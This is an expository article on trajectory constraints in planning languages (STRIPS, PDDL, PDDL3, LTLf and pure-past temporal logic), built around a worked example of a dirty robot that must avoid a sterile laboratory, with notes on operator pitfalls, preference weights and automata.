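# Trajectory constraints and safety conditions in planning languages

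## Planning problems, plans and state trajectories

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding a sequence of actions that leads from a known starting situation to a goal. A program that does this, called a planner, searches a formal model of the world that describes what can be true, which actions are possible and what each action changes. It finishes searching before any action is carried out. People write these models in planning languages, some of which can also express rules about the course of a plan as a whole, for example that a dangerous state must never occur or that one thing must happen before another. Researchers call such a rule a trajectory constraint. Trajectory constraints are an obvious way to express safety conditions, because the modeller can specify what must not happen during the plan and the planner then looks for a plan that avoids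 it.

The basic scheme comes from robotics. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) described a problem solver for robot research at SRI, the Stanford Research Institute, where the tasks were navigating and rearranging objects. It gave each possible step an operator, which consists of a name, preconditions and effects. The operator only describes the step, and a separate routine makes the robot act. Nilsson and Fikes asked readers to keep the two apart because a planner applies operators to models, while a robot executes routines. Anything a planner establishes about a plan therefore concerns the operators.

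### The parts of a planning problem

A building has five rooms, A to E. Doors join A to B, B to C, A to D, D to E and E to C, and each door works in both directions. Room B is a sterile laboratory. A dirty robot carrying a crate starts in A and must reach C. It can wash only in A.

To turn this into a classical planning problem, the simplest and most studied kind, a modeller has to supply four things. Bonassi, Gerevini and colleagues (2021), in *On Planning with Qualitative State-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL3 by Compiling them Away*, write them as a tuple ⟨F, A, I, G⟩:

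- F is a set of fluents, basic statements that are true or false in each state, such as "the robot is in room B".
- A is a set of actions. Each has a precondition, which says when the robot can take it, and effects, which say what it changes.
- I is the initial state.
- G is the goal, a logical formula over the fluents.

F and A form the vocabulary of the model, and the preconditions and effects form its action model. A state is the set of fluents that are true in it. The robot's problem needs six fluents that can change, one for the robot being in each of the five rooms and one for it being dirty. The crate needs none, because no action puts it down. The initial state is {in A, dirty} and the goal is "in C".

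Six fluents allow 2⁶ = 64 different sets, but most are impossible, such as those that put the robot in three rooms at once. The robot must be in exactly one of five rooms and either dirty or clean, which leaves 5 × 2 = 10 states. A plan that starts in one of these states never leaves them, because a move deletes one location and adds another.

Applying an action is a small piece of set arithmetic. In the version that Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, set out, an action *a* has a list of fluents it makes true, Add(*a*), and a list it makes false, Del(*a*). If its precondition holds in state *s*, the next state is

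(*s* \ Del(*a*)) ∪ Add(*a*),

that is, the old state with the deleted fluents taken out and the added ones put in. If the precondition does not hold, there is no next state and the action is unavailable. Moving from A to B deletes "in A" and adds "in B". Washing has the precondition "in A" and deletes "dirty".

### From a plan to its trajectory

A plan is a sequence of actions ⟨a₀, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁⟩. Applying the actions in order from the initial state yields a sequence of states ⟨s₀, s₁, …, sₙ⟩, called the state trajectory. The trajectory has one more state than the plan has actions because it includes the initial state. Bonassi and colleagues, as is usual in classical planning, call the plan valid if s₀ is the initial state, each action's precondition holds in the state where it is applied, and the goal holds in sₙ.

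Finding the shortest plan for the robot takes a few lines of search. In the initial state it has three options: wash, move to B, or move to D. None of them puts it in C. One more move from B does, and nothing else gets there in two steps, because D has no door to C. So there is exactly one shortest plan, A to B to C, and its trajectory is

{in A, dirty}, {in B, dirty}, {in C, dirty}.

The dirty robot has walked through the sterile laboratory.

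Real planning problems can have too many states and actions to list. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) describes a freight company with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations, where the action of loading a container onto a truck has 250 × 250 × 720 = 45 million versions. Deciding whether a classical problem has any plan is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. For these reasons, modellers describe states through fluents and leave the planner to generate the states it needs, rather than listing them all.

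In classical planning, each action has exactly one result in a given state, and only the plan's actions change the world. According to a standard textbook that Klassen and colleagues quote, the second assumption rules out both other actors and events that no actor causes. Under these assumptions, the initial state and the plan determine the whole trajectory. Anyone who has the model can therefore write out the trajectory before the robot moves and check it against any rule.

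### Unlisted facts and unmentioned changes

The description of the robot's initial state, {in A, dirty}, omits four of the six fluents, and a planner treats those four as false. This is the closed-world assumption, which Reiter (1977) introduced for databases in *On Closed World Data Bases*. If an airline's database has no entry for a flight from Vancouver to Toulouse, one concludes that there is no such flight, rather than that its existence is unknown.

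Reiter wanted to avoid listing negative facts explicitly. In his example, four teachers and three students make twelve possible pairs, and the database lists only the four in which the teacher teaches the student. Ordinary logic cannot determine from this list who does not teach student B, because the absence of an entry proves nothing. One would have to add the eight negative facts by hand, and in most domains negative facts far outnumber positive ones. Treating absent facts as false makes this unnecessary, but Reiter stated plainly that the convention presumes total knowledge of the domain.

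If the modeller forgets to write "dirty" into the initial state, the consequences in the robot's building could be serious. The planner will treat the robot as clean, rather than as possibly dirty, and every check on the trajectory will confirm that the robot is clean in B.

The closed-world assumption concerns a single state, whereas the frame assumption concerns the transition from one state to the next and holds that whatever an action does not mention stays the same. Textbooks sometimes confuse the two. Aiello and Georgievski first explain that a statement counts as false unless it can be shown to be true, but then describe the closed-world assumption as everything unstated remaining the same, which is the frame assumption.

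Nilsson and Fikes adopted this second convention to avoid a problem in an earlier system by Green, which treated planning as theorem proving. Green's system required a special axiom for every relation that an action did not change. After a robot moved, the system might have to prove that a box on the other side of the room was still where it had been. Nilsson and Fikes instead named only the relations that an operator affects and assumed that the rest remain valid. The five-room building has ten possible moves, two through each door, and one washing action. A move changes two fluents and leaves four unchanged, while washing changes one and leaves five unchanged. Without the convention, a modeller would have to write 10 × 4 + 5 = 45 statements that a fluent does not change, even for this small example.

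Here too, omitting an effect from the model amounts to saying that it doesn't happen. If room D were a coal cellar and the modeller had not specified that passing through it makes the robot dirty, a robot that washed in A and then went through D and E to C would arrive covered in coal dust but still be clean in the model.

### PDDL and its two files

The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) is the standard notation for problems of this kind. A committee designed it for a 1998 planning competition so that different planners could compete on the same problems. Its manual, *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998), describes the language as a way to express the "physics" of a domain: its predicates, the possible actions and their effects. The committee deliberately left hints about how to search for a plan to each planner's own extensions.

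PDDL separates the domain from the problem. The domain file contains what holds for every task of a kind, namely the predicates, from which the fluents come, and the actions. The problem file contains what is particular to one task: the objects, the initial state and the goal. One domain file can serve any number of problem files. For the robot, the domain file could read:

```
(define (domain building)
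  (:requirements :strips :typing)
  (:types room)
  (:predicates (in ?r - room) (dirty)
               (door ?x ?y - room) (basin ?r - room))
  (:action move
    :parameters (?x ?y - room)
    :precondition (and (in ?x) (door ?x ?y))
    :effect (and (in ?y) (not (in ?x))))
  (:action wash
    :parameters (?r - room)
    :precondition (and (in ?r) (basin ?r))
    :effect (not (dirty))))
```

Names with a question mark are variables, so that a single entry for `move` covers every pair of rooms. The `:requirements` line declares which features of the language the domain uses, and a planner that lacks one of them can skip the domain. The problem file fills in the building:

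```
(define (problem crate-to-c)
  (:domain building)
  (:objects a b c d e - room)
  (:init (in a) (dirty) (basin a)
         (door a b) (door b a) (door b c) (door c b)
         (door a d) (door d a) (door d e) (door e d)
         (door e c) (door c e))
  (:goal (in c)))
```

These few lines rely on both conventions. There is no door from A to C because the file lists none, and the robot stays dirty when it moves because dirt does not appear in the effect of `move`. The manual provides a requirement, `:open-world`, that lifts the closed-world assumption for domains in which an unlisted statement may be true.

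Neither file contains the fact that B is sterile. Nothing in the task as stated called for it.

### A goal about the last state only

The two-move plan is no malfunction. It is valid, and it is the shortest. At least two harmless plans exist, each one action longer:

| Plan | States passed through | Goal reached | Dirty robot in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B to C | A dirty, B dirty, C dirty | yes | yes |
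| wash, then A to B to C | A dirty, A clean, B clean, C clean | yes | no |
| A to D to E to C | A dirty, D dirty, E dirty, C dirty | yes | no |

The goal "in C" is true at the end of all three plans, so a planner can only choose among them by length, and the bad plan is the shortest.

Changing the goal cannot fix this, because the direct route and the detour through D and E end in the same state, {in C, dirty}. A goal formula is evaluated only in that final state, so with these fluents no formula can accept the detour and reject the direct route. Requiring the robot to be in C and clean makes the shortest plan harmless, since the robot then washes before it sets out, but it also rules out the good detour. It still admits a plan in which the dirty robot goes into B, comes back to A, washes and starts again.

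Modellers have long used goals to protect things, within this limit. In an example from the 1998 manual, a briefcase is at home with a paycheck inside it, and the briefcase and a dictionary need to be at work. Anything in the briefcase travels with it, so the quickest plan would be to put the dictionary in and take the briefcase to work with the paycheck still inside. The goal therefore includes a third condition, that the paycheck be at home. A valid plan must then include taking the paycheck out at some point, but it can still involve carrying the paycheck to the office and back first.

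The first version of PDDL had a feature called safety constraints, but it too allowed plans to pass through unsafe states. Ghallab and colleagues introduce these constraints as background goals to satisfy "throughout the planning process", yet their definition requires only that none be false at the end of the plan. A plan can therefore violate a constraint along the way, provided the constraint is true again by the end. Their example is a software robot that must not delete files without a backup on tape. In the building example, a safety constraint against being in B while dirty would allow the two-move plan, because the robot has left B by the end. According to the International Planning Competition's *PDDL papers*, an annotated list of the documents that define the language, the subset for the 2000 competition left out safety constraints and other features that the first competition had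 not used.

PDDL3, the version of the language for the 2006 competition, changed this. In *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, Gerevini and Long (2006) observe that earlier versions evaluated a top-level goal only in the final state. They redefined validity so that the whole trajectory must satisfy the goal, and added operators for saying what must hold always, at some time, or before something else. A modeller can use these operators to state the missing rule directly, that the robot is never in B while dirty. The two-move plan is then invalid, and both longer plans are still valid.

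The rule is about the fluents `in` and `dirty`, though, while the lab's owners care about dirt on a laboratory floor. For most of the field's history, the same people wrote the model and the goal. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, argue that the goal therefore covered just those parts of the modelled state that its author wanted changed or left alone. Someone who sets a goal for a model learned from data may not know which fluents it contains, or may misjudge what they refer to, such as how small an object must be before a predicate called "small" applies to it. Someone who writes a rule about the states on the way to the goal has the same problem. Can people rely on such a rule to keep a dirty robot out of the laboratory if they wrote the model themselves, and can they still rely on it if a program learned the model?

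## The trajectory constraints of PDDL3

In PDDL3, the rule that keeps a dirty robot out of room B takes a single line. Alfonso Gerevini and Derek Long designed the language for the fifth International Planning Competition, mainly to encourage better plans rather than to express safety conditions. Earlier competitions had mainly compared how quickly planners found a plan. *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2005) points out that in a domain without numbers, a modeller could judge a plan only by its size. The modeller could not ask for every airplane to do some of the work, or for no truck to visit a city twice.

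PDDL3 lets a modeller put constraints in either the problem file or the domain file. Gerevini and Long justified constraints in the domain file by pointing to safety and operating conditions that "are not physical limitations", such as laws and operating procedures. The dirty robot is an example. It can physically roll into the laboratory, so the `move` action is right to allow it, and the ban belongs in a constraint. *BNF Description of PDDL3.0* (Gerevini and Long, 2005), the language's official grammar, allows preferences among the constraints in the problem file but not among those in the domain file. A valid plan can violate a preference and incur a penalty, but it must satisfy every constraint in the domain file.

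Safety has since become more prominent among the stated uses of the PDDL3 operators. *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues, 2025) still uses five of the operators with their original meaning, and the first use it names for them is capturing safety requirements.

### The operators

Let ⟨s₀, …, sₙ⟩ be the state trajectory of a plan, and let φ and ψ be formulas about single states. A goal without any operator still concerns only sₙ, and a modeller can also write it as `at end`. PDDL3 adds nine other operators:

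| Operator | Satisfied when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `(always φ)` | φ holds in every sᵢ | `(always (not (and (in b) (dirty))))`: the robot is never in B while dirty |
| `(sometime φ)` | φ holds in at least one sᵢ | `(sometime (in d))`: the robot passes through D |
| `(at-most-once φ)` | the states in which φ holds, if any, form one unbroken run | `(at-most-once (in a))`: after leaving A, the robot never returns |
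| `(sometime-before φ ψ)` | for every sᵢ with φ there is an sⱼ with ψ and j < i | `(sometime-before (in b) (in d))`: the robot visits D before B |
| `(sometime-after φ ψ)` | for every sᵢ with φ there is an sⱼ with ψ and j ≥ i | `(sometime-after (in d) (not (dirty)))`: a robot in D is clean then or later |
| `(within t φ)` | φ holds in some sᵢ with i ≤ t | `(within 3 (in c))`: the robot is in C after at most three actions |
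| `(always-within t φ ψ)` | for every sᵢ with φ there is an sⱼ with ψ and i ≤ j ≤ i + t | `(always-within 1 (in b) (in c))`: from B, the robot goes straight to C |
| `(hold-during u₁ u₂ φ)` | φ holds in every sᵢ with u₁ ≤ i < u₂, or in sₙ if n ≤ u₁ | `(hold-during 0 2 (in a))`: the robot is still in A after its first action |
| `(hold-after t φ)` | φ holds in some sᵢ with i > t, or in sₙ if n ≤ t | `(hold-after 3 (in c))`: the robot is in C at some point after s₃, or at the end of a shorter plan |

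The numbers count states here because the robot takes one action at a time. In domains where actions have durations, the numbers are times. The definitions follow *Dealing with Numeric and Metric Time Constraints in PDDL3* (Bonassi, Gerevini and Scala, 2024), which uses the journal version of the language from *Deterministic Planning in the Fifth International Planning Competition* (Gerevini and Saetti, 2009). The 2005 report has a few errors. Some are harmless, such as a wrong index in the definition of `sometime`, but others change what a rule means.

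One of these concerns `at-most-once`, which counts stretches of time, not states or actions. A robot that washes before it sets out is in A in both s₀ and s₁, which counts as a single visit. The 2005 report defines this correctly, but its translation into temporal logic requires φ to become false again before the plan ends. Under that translation, `(at-most-once (in c))` would rule out every plan for the crate, since they all end with the robot in C.

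The arguments of `(sometime-before φ ψ)` are easy to reverse, because the condition that must hold first is written second. The operator is also strict, requiring ψ to hold in an earlier state than φ, whereas `sometime-after` accepts ψ in the same state. Every trajectory therefore satisfies `(sometime-after φ φ)`, but a trajectory satisfies `(sometime-before φ φ)` only if φ never holds. If φ already holds in s₀, there is no earlier state for ψ to hold in, so the problem has no valid plan. Gerevini and Long give the example of a truck that may visit one city only after another, and add in brackets that no truck starts in the restricted city.

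A single ψ is enough for any number of later φs, which makes `sometime-before` a poor substitute for `always` in a safety rule. Imagine again that D is a coal cellar and makes the robot dirty. A modeller who wants the robot to wash before it enters the laboratory might write `(sometime-before (in b) (not (dirty)))`. The robot could then wash in A, pick up coal dust in D, return to A and roll into B. This plan satisfies the rule because the robot was clean at some point before it entered B. It violates the `always` rule, which requires the robot to be clean whenever it is in B.

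The most misleading name is `hold-after`, which formally requires φ to be true in only one state after time *t*. Marzal, Babli and colleagues (2017) also read the definition this way in *Handling PDDL3.0 State Trajectory Constraints with Temporal Landmarks*. Gerevini and Long paraphrased it in 2005 as φ being true after time *t*. Green, ChrisE2018 and Dolejsi go further in *Domain*, a page of the community reference planning.wiki, and say that φ must then remain true forever. The wiki's example, `(hold-after 40 (empty lorry1))`, is satisfied by a lorry that is empty in state 41 and full from state 42 onwards. A modeller who wants the lorry to stay empty can use `hold-during` instead, from 41 to some number larger than any plan will reach.

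### Two rules for the sterile room

Room B exists only in the problem file, so a rule in the domain file can't mention it by name. The modeller adds a predicate `sterile` to the domain, lists `(sterile b)` in the initial state, and writes the rule for all rooms:

```
(:constraints
  (always (forall (?r - room)
    (imply (and (in ?r) (sterile ?r))
           (not (dirty))))))
```

This lengthens the shortest valid plan from two actions to three, whether the robot washes first or goes round through D and E.

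`always` also applies to the initial state. If the robot starts out dirty in B, s₀ already violates the rule and no plan can satisfy it, even one that leaves B immediately. Bonassi and colleagues (2024) describe a compiler that checks for this before search begins and reports that the problem is unsolvable.

Now suppose that D holds the visitors' register and that the robot has to sign in before it enters the laboratory. This time the rule goes into the problem file:

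```
(:constraints (sometime-before (in b) (in d)))
```

If this is the only rule, the route through B takes four moves, A to D to A to B to C. The route A to D to E to C takes three and satisfies the rule because the robot never enters B. A planner looking for the shortest plan will choose it. The four-move plan is also valid, but it takes a dirty robot through the laboratory, because signing the register does not clean the robot. Under both rules, going through B takes five actions, including the wash, and going round still takes three.

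### What Gerevini and Long left out

The competing teams had little time to adapt their planners, so Gerevini and Long kept the language small. Its operators apply only to formulas about single states, so they cannot be nested. Some common combinations have their own operators. For example, `(sometime-after φ ψ)` means "always, if φ, then sometime ψ". But PDDL3 has no operator for others, such as Gerevini and Long's example that a truck arriving at a depot must stay there until someone has loaded it. Marzal and colleagues note that one also cannot require a fact to become true by a deadline and then stay true, because this would put an `always` inside a `within`. At the end of their document, Gerevini and Long give nine more lines of grammar that would lift this restriction, but they did not allow them in the competition. More general temporal logics such as LTLf permit unrestricted nesting.

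PDDL3 also leaves out an operator for "in the next state", which other planning systems of the time used to guide search. In a plan with parallel actions, an unrelated action elsewhere may produce the next state.

Preconditions can't contain temporal operators either, so a modeller can't directly make a truck's past inspection a precondition for loading it.

Finally, the constraints apply to states, not actions. Gerevini and Long saw the value of constraints on actions but postponed them. Suppose the robot can wash with water or with solvent, and the only effect of either action is to delete `dirty`. Two plans that differ only in this choice pass through the same states, so no constraint on states can accept one and reject the other. Bonassi, Gerevini and Scala (2022), in *Planning with Qualitative Action-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL*, make the same point with two abstract actions that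 differ only in their preconditions. They also give the example of making a truck drive from one city to another. It isn't enough to require that the truck be in the second city at some time, because it may have come from somewhere else.

Modellers can get round this with a marker fluent, a fluent whose only job is to record that an action has taken place. Say that solvent fumes must not get into the laboratory. The modeller gives the solvent wash an additional effect, `(used-solvent)`, which no action deletes, and adds the rule

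```
(always (not (and (in b) (used-solvent))))
```

This forbids entering B at any point after a solvent wash. If the fumes disperse quickly and the robot only has to avoid entering B directly after the wash, every action other than the solvent wash and the move into B should delete the marker. A marker also makes up for the lack of temporal operators in preconditions. For example, inspecting the truck adds `(inspected)`, which is an ordinary precondition of loading it.

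Adding markers by hand is laborious, because the modeller has to revise the actions for each new rule and can forget a marker. If a second action also uses solvent but lacks the marker, `used-solvent` stays false under the frame assumption when the robot performs it, and a plan in which the robot then enters B still counts as valid. The system of Bonassi and colleagues revises the actions automatically. Its constraints name actions directly, and the program adds "done" fluents, which record that an action has occurred, and "request" fluents, which block all actions except those that a rule requires next.

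### Preconditions, goals, hard constraints and preferences

PDDL3 has four ways of putting a condition on a plan:

| | Where it applies | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | the state in which the robot would take the action | the action is unavailable |
| Goal | the last state | the plan is invalid |
| Hard constraint | the whole trajectory | the plan is invalid |
| Preference | a precondition, a goal or a trajectory | the plan remains valid but may cost more |

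The modeller could also write the laboratory rule as a precondition that lets the robot `move` into a sterile room only if it is clean. In the five-room building, this would allow exactly the same plans. In a larger model it is riskier, because the modeller has to find every action that could break the rule. If a colleague later adds an action for repairing a leaking pump, which soils the robot where it stands, the `always` rule will stop a clean robot from entering B and repairing a pump there, but the precondition on `move` will not. One advantage of the precondition is that a robot that starts out dirty in B can leave.

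A preference looks like a constraint with a label:

```
(:constraints
  (preference clean-lab
    (always (not (and (in b) (dirty))))))
```

A preference always counts as true in deciding whether a plan is valid. According to *PDDL3.0*, the IPC-5 competition's page on the language, preferences affect the quality of plans without restricting which plans are valid. So the two-move plan through B is valid again, and whether a planner avoids it depends on the plan metric, the formula in the problem file that scores each plan.

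The metric refers to a preference through the expression `(is-violated clean-lab)`. Its value is the number of preferences with that name that the plan violates, regardless of how badly it violates them. The position of a quantifier therefore affects the count. In an example by Gerevini and Long, a group of tourists should visit Paris. If "for all tourists" is inside the preference, the count is 1 whether one tourist misses Paris or all of them do. If it is outside, each tourist who misses Paris adds 1.

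For a fleet of ten robots and a sterile laboratory, putting the quantifier inside the preference would mean that once one dirty robot has entered, the other nine can follow without adding to the penalty. Even with a single robot, an `always` preference incurs the same penalty whether it fails in one state or in fifty, so once the rule is broken, following it for the rest of the plan does not reduce the penalty. Gerevini and Long mention the length of time a rule is false as a possible later refinement. A preference in a precondition, however, incurs the penalty again each time the action occurs while the preference is false, so a preference in the precondition of `move` could penalize every dirty entry.

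### How large a penalty has to be

Let each action take one unit of time, and let the penalty for violating `clean-lab` be 0.5:

```
(:metric minimize
  (+ (total-time) (* 0.5 (is-violated clean-lab))))
```

The direct plan costs 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, and both harmless plans cost 3. A planner that minimizes cost will therefore send the dirty robot through the laboratory, which is correct under the model. With a penalty of *w*, the direct plan costs 2 + *w*, so the planner breaks the rule whenever *w* is below 1. At exactly 1 the plans tie, and above 1 the robot washes or takes the detour. In general, the planner breaks a preference when the penalty is smaller than the added cost of satisfying it.

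Gerevini and Long illustrate how preferences are meant to work with the example of someone who has three jobs to finish and would also like a coffee break, company during the break, and time to review a paper. The penalties for missing these are 2, 4 and 1, and each hour of work adds 5. A plan that takes four hours and violates all three preferences has a total penalty of 20 + 7 = 27. The plan that satisfies all three takes eight hours and has a total of 40, the worst of the three plans they compare.

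The penalty needed to enforce a safety rule depends on the rest of the model. A weight of 2 is enough in the current building. But if washing takes four hours instead of one and someone locks the door between D and E, the only harmless plan costs 6, while the direct plan costs 4, including the penalty of 2. The robot then goes through the laboratory dirty again, even though the rule and its weight haven't changed. The weight in a problem file has to exceed the extra cost of the longest detour the rule could ever require, and Gerevini and Long concede that it may be impossible to determine such a number.

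They suggest a metric in which time can never outweigh the rule:

```
(:metric minimize
  (+ (is-violated clean-lab) (- 1 (/ 1 (total-time)))))
```

The metric is now 1 + (1 − 1/2) = 1.5 for the direct plan, about 0.67 for a harmless plan of three actions, and 0.99 for one of a hundred. It stays below 1 however long the detour, so the planner, which minimizes the metric, will take the detour and use time only to choose between plans that all obey the rule or all break it. Gerevini and Long do not mention that the metric works only if no plan takes less than one unit of time. Suppose the unit is an hour, the direct plan takes a quarter of an hour, and the harmless one takes half an hour. Then the metric is 1 + (1 − 4) = −2 for the direct plan and 1 − 2 = −1 for the harmless one, so the planner picks the direct plan. Measuring time in seconds avoids this.

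### When a safety condition can be a preference

Preferences got most of the attention at the competition. Four of the six problem categories at IPC-5 used the new features, and only one of those four was labelled as constraints. In a test problem that Gerevini and Long print, trucks buy goods at markets and bring them to a depot. One preference, which might well be a safety rule in a real yard, is that two trucks should never be at the same market at once. Violating it adds a penalty of 2, while falling short of the desired stock of a product adds at least 8. Gerevini and Long explain that, in this problem, how the goals are achieved mostly matters less than achieving them. That is reasonable for a delivery benchmark, but in a sterile laboratory how the goals are achieved should matter more. Hard constraints were difficult for the planners of the time, and Gerevini and Saetti list them among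 the problems that still needed research after the competition.

A safety condition can reasonably be a preference if breaking it does limited harm that someone would willingly accept for a gain elsewhere. If a dirty robot in B means forty minutes of mopping, forty minutes is a sensible penalty, and a plan that requires the mopping but saves an hour is a good one. The penalty should be in the same unit as the other terms of the metric and apply to each violation separately.

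In a second case, no plan can satisfy the rule, so a planner given a hard constraint returns no plan. This is usually acceptable for a crate delivery, since the crate can wait while a person looks into the problem. It is not acceptable if the robot is already in the laboratory and dirty, or if the crate contains medicine that a patient needs within the hour. In these situations, a preference with the time-bounded metric will give a plan that breaks the rule only if every plan does. But the metric does not distinguish a short violation from a long one, so if the planner is to keep the damage small, the modeller has to split the rule into several preferences or attach it to actions.

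Where neither applies, the condition should be a hard constraint. Preferences and hard constraints can also be combined. Gerevini and Long give an example of a preference that every planetary rover's energy stay above 5 units. A modeller could add a hard constraint that it never fall to 0. The planner could then use up the safety margin when that is worth the penalty, but could not strand a rover.

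## Temporal-logic goals and the kinds of rule they express

PDDL3 uses a selection of operators from temporal logic, a richer language that planning researchers first used to speed up search. In the 1990s, Fahiem Bacchus and Froduald Kabanza built TLPlan, a planner that searches forwards from the initial state and is guided by advice the modeller writes as temporal formulas. For stacking blocks, typical advice is never to take apart a tower that already matches the goal. TLPlan discards a partial plan, and all its possible extensions, as soon as the plan breaks the formula.

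After each action, TLPlan rewrites the formula into what the rest of the plan still has to satisfy, instead of rechecking the whole partial plan. This technique is called formula progression. "Always φ" stays unchanged after a state in which φ holds and becomes "false" after one in which it doesn't. "Eventually φ" stays unchanged until φ holds, then becomes "true".

The same technique works for requirements, since the planner again drops every plan that breaks the formula, but the reason for dropping plans is different. Good advice removes only unneeded plans, such as those in which the robot goes straight back to the room it came from, and a planner without the advice would still find a valid plan, only later. The rule against being in B while dirty is a requirement, and it intentionally removes the shortest plan. Bacchus and Kabanza also used formulas as temporally extended goals, which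 are goals about the whole trajectory.

### Temporal logic on finite trajectories

Computer scientists originally used linear temporal logic to specify programs that run forever. Plans end, so planning uses a variant for finite sequences, LTLf. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, define it by stating when a formula is true at position *i* of a trajectory ⟨s₀, …, sₙ⟩. A formula about single states is true at *i* if it holds in sᵢ, and "not", "and" and "or" work as usual. The temporal operators are:

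| Formula | Name | True at position *i* when |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | next | *i* < *n* and φ is true at *i* + 1 |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ is true at some *j* with *i* ≤ *j* ≤ *n*, and φ is true at every *k* with *i* ≤ *k* < *j* |
| F φ | eventually | φ is true at some *j* with *i* ≤ *j* ≤ *n* |
| G φ | always | φ is true at every *j* with *i* ≤ *j* ≤ *n* |

A trajectory satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 0. Only the temporal operators X and U are basic, because F φ abbreviates "true U φ" and G φ abbreviates ¬F ¬φ. The formula φ U ψ requires ψ to hold at some point. Weak until, written φ W ψ, removes this requirement and is defined as (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ.

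Each PDDL3 operator is a fixed pattern in this language:

| PDDL3 | LTLf |
|---|---|
| `(always φ)` | G φ |
| `(sometime φ)` | F φ |
| `(sometime-after φ ψ)` | G(φ → F ψ) |
| `(sometime-before φ ψ)` | ¬φ W (ψ ∧ ¬φ) |
| `(at-most-once φ)` | G(φ → (φ W G ¬φ)) |
| `(within 2 φ)` | φ ∨ X φ ∨ X X φ |

The other timed operators also become chains of next operators. `at-most-once` is easy to get wrong. The 2005 report on PDDL3 defined it too strictly. *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2015) translates it as G(φ → (φ W ¬φ)), omitting the G before ¬φ. Every trajectory satisfies this formula, because once φ is true, it either stays true to the end or turns false at some point.

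Temporal logic also allows rules that PDDL3 does not. Under the register rule from the building, `(sometime-before (in b) (in d))`, one signature in D covers every later visit to the laboratory. Suppose the owners want the signature to lapse whenever the robot has been in C, where outsiders collect their crates. After each visit to C, the robot must then sign again before it enters B:

G(in C → (¬in B W in D))

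This nests a `sometime-before` inside an `always`, which the PDDL3 grammar forbids. A modeller limited to PDDL3 needs a marker fluent that entering D sets to true and entering C sets to false.

### From a formula to an automaton

A finite automaton reads a trajectory one state at a time and accepts or rejects it at the end. It remembers nothing except which of a fixed number of modes it is in (the usual word is "states", but the world has those already). For the register rule, including both the first signature and its lapse, three modes are enough. The table gives the next mode for each room that the automaton reads:

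| Current mode | A or E | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unsigned (start) | unsigned | broken | unsigned | signed |
| signed | signed | signed | unsigned | signed |
| broken | broken | broken | broken | broken |

The automaton accepts if it ends in "unsigned" or "signed". Suppose the robot has to take its crate to C and come back to A. Leaving dirt aside, here are two plans that differ only in the way back:

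| | s₀ | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | s₆ | s₇ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back through E and D | A | D | A | B | C | E | D | A |
| Mode | unsigned | signed | signed | signed | unsigned | unsigned | signed | signed |
| Back through B | A | D | A | B | C | B | A | |
| Mode | unsigned | signed | signed | signed | unsigned | **broken** | broken | |

The automaton accepts the first plan and rejects the second. Both plans satisfy the plain PDDL3 rule, because in each the robot visits D before its first visit to B.

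To plan under the rule, a planner can search over pairs of a world state and an automaton mode. The building has ten states and the automaton has three modes, so there are at most thirty pairs. The rule about the whole trajectory then becomes a condition that the mode in the last pair is not "broken".

Every LTLf formula has such an automaton, but it can be far larger than the formula. De Giacomo and Rubin (2018), in *Automata-Theoretic Foundations of FOND Planning for LTLf and LDLf Goals*, give an example in which a trajectory shows a series of *n*-digit binary codes, then a marker, then one more code, which must match one of those before the marker. The size of the formula grows only with *n*². The automaton, however, needs a separate mode for each set of codes that could have appeared before the marker. There are 2ⁿ possible codes and therefore 2^(2ⁿ) such sets, which means 256 modes for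 three digits and more than four billion for five.

A nondeterministic automaton avoids the second exponential by guessing which early code will matter and storing only that one. This is enough when each action has a single result, because the planner chooses the entire trajectory and can choose the guesses with it. It is not enough when the environment determines some of the results, because the right guess may depend on later results that the planner can't predict.

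### Judging a rule from the history

Pure-past temporal logic avoids guessing altogether. Its formulas look backwards from the last state. Y φ ("yesterday") means that φ was true one state earlier, O φ ("once") that it has been true at some time, and H φ ("historically") that it has been true all along. φ S ψ ("since") means that ψ was true at some point and φ has been true in every state after it. The whole register rule now fits in one line:

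H(in B → (¬in C S in D))

Whenever the robot is in B, it must have been in D, and not in C since then.

Bonassi, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023), in *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic*, show why such a formula is cheap to evaluate. They use the equivalence

φ S ψ ≡ ψ ∨ (φ ∧ Y(φ S ψ)).

For the robot, this means the signature is valid now if the robot is in D, or if it is not in C and the signature was valid one state ago. A planner only has to store two bits, one for whether the signature is valid and one for whether the rule has held so far. Until has a similar equivalence, φ U ψ ≡ ψ ∨ (φ ∧ X(φ U ψ)), but its value depends on the next state, which does not exist yet.

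The number of bits grows at most linearly with the length of the formula. Since *k* bits have 2ᵏ combinations, the size of the deterministic automaton for a past formula is at most exponential in that length, whereas the automaton for an LTLf formula can be doubly exponential.

The two logics can express exactly the same rules, and the automaton for the example with the codes needs 2^(2ⁿ) modes in either one. A past formula for that example must therefore have roughly 2ⁿ parts. *FOND Planning for Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic Goals* (Bonassi, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2023) notes that the best known methods for translating between the logics take triply exponential time. The past logic therefore saves computation only for rules that people can state compactly about the past. These include all the PDDL3 operators and, I expect, most conditions of the form "only if such and such has happened".

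### Safety and liveness

Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider gave the standard definitions of safety and liveness in *Defining Liveness* (1985), for runs that never end. A rule is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can repair the violation. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies the rule. The ban on being in B while dirty is a safety property, and `(sometime (in d))` is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every rule combines a safety property with a liveness property. For example, "φ until ψ" combines the safety property φ W ψ with the liveness property F ψ.

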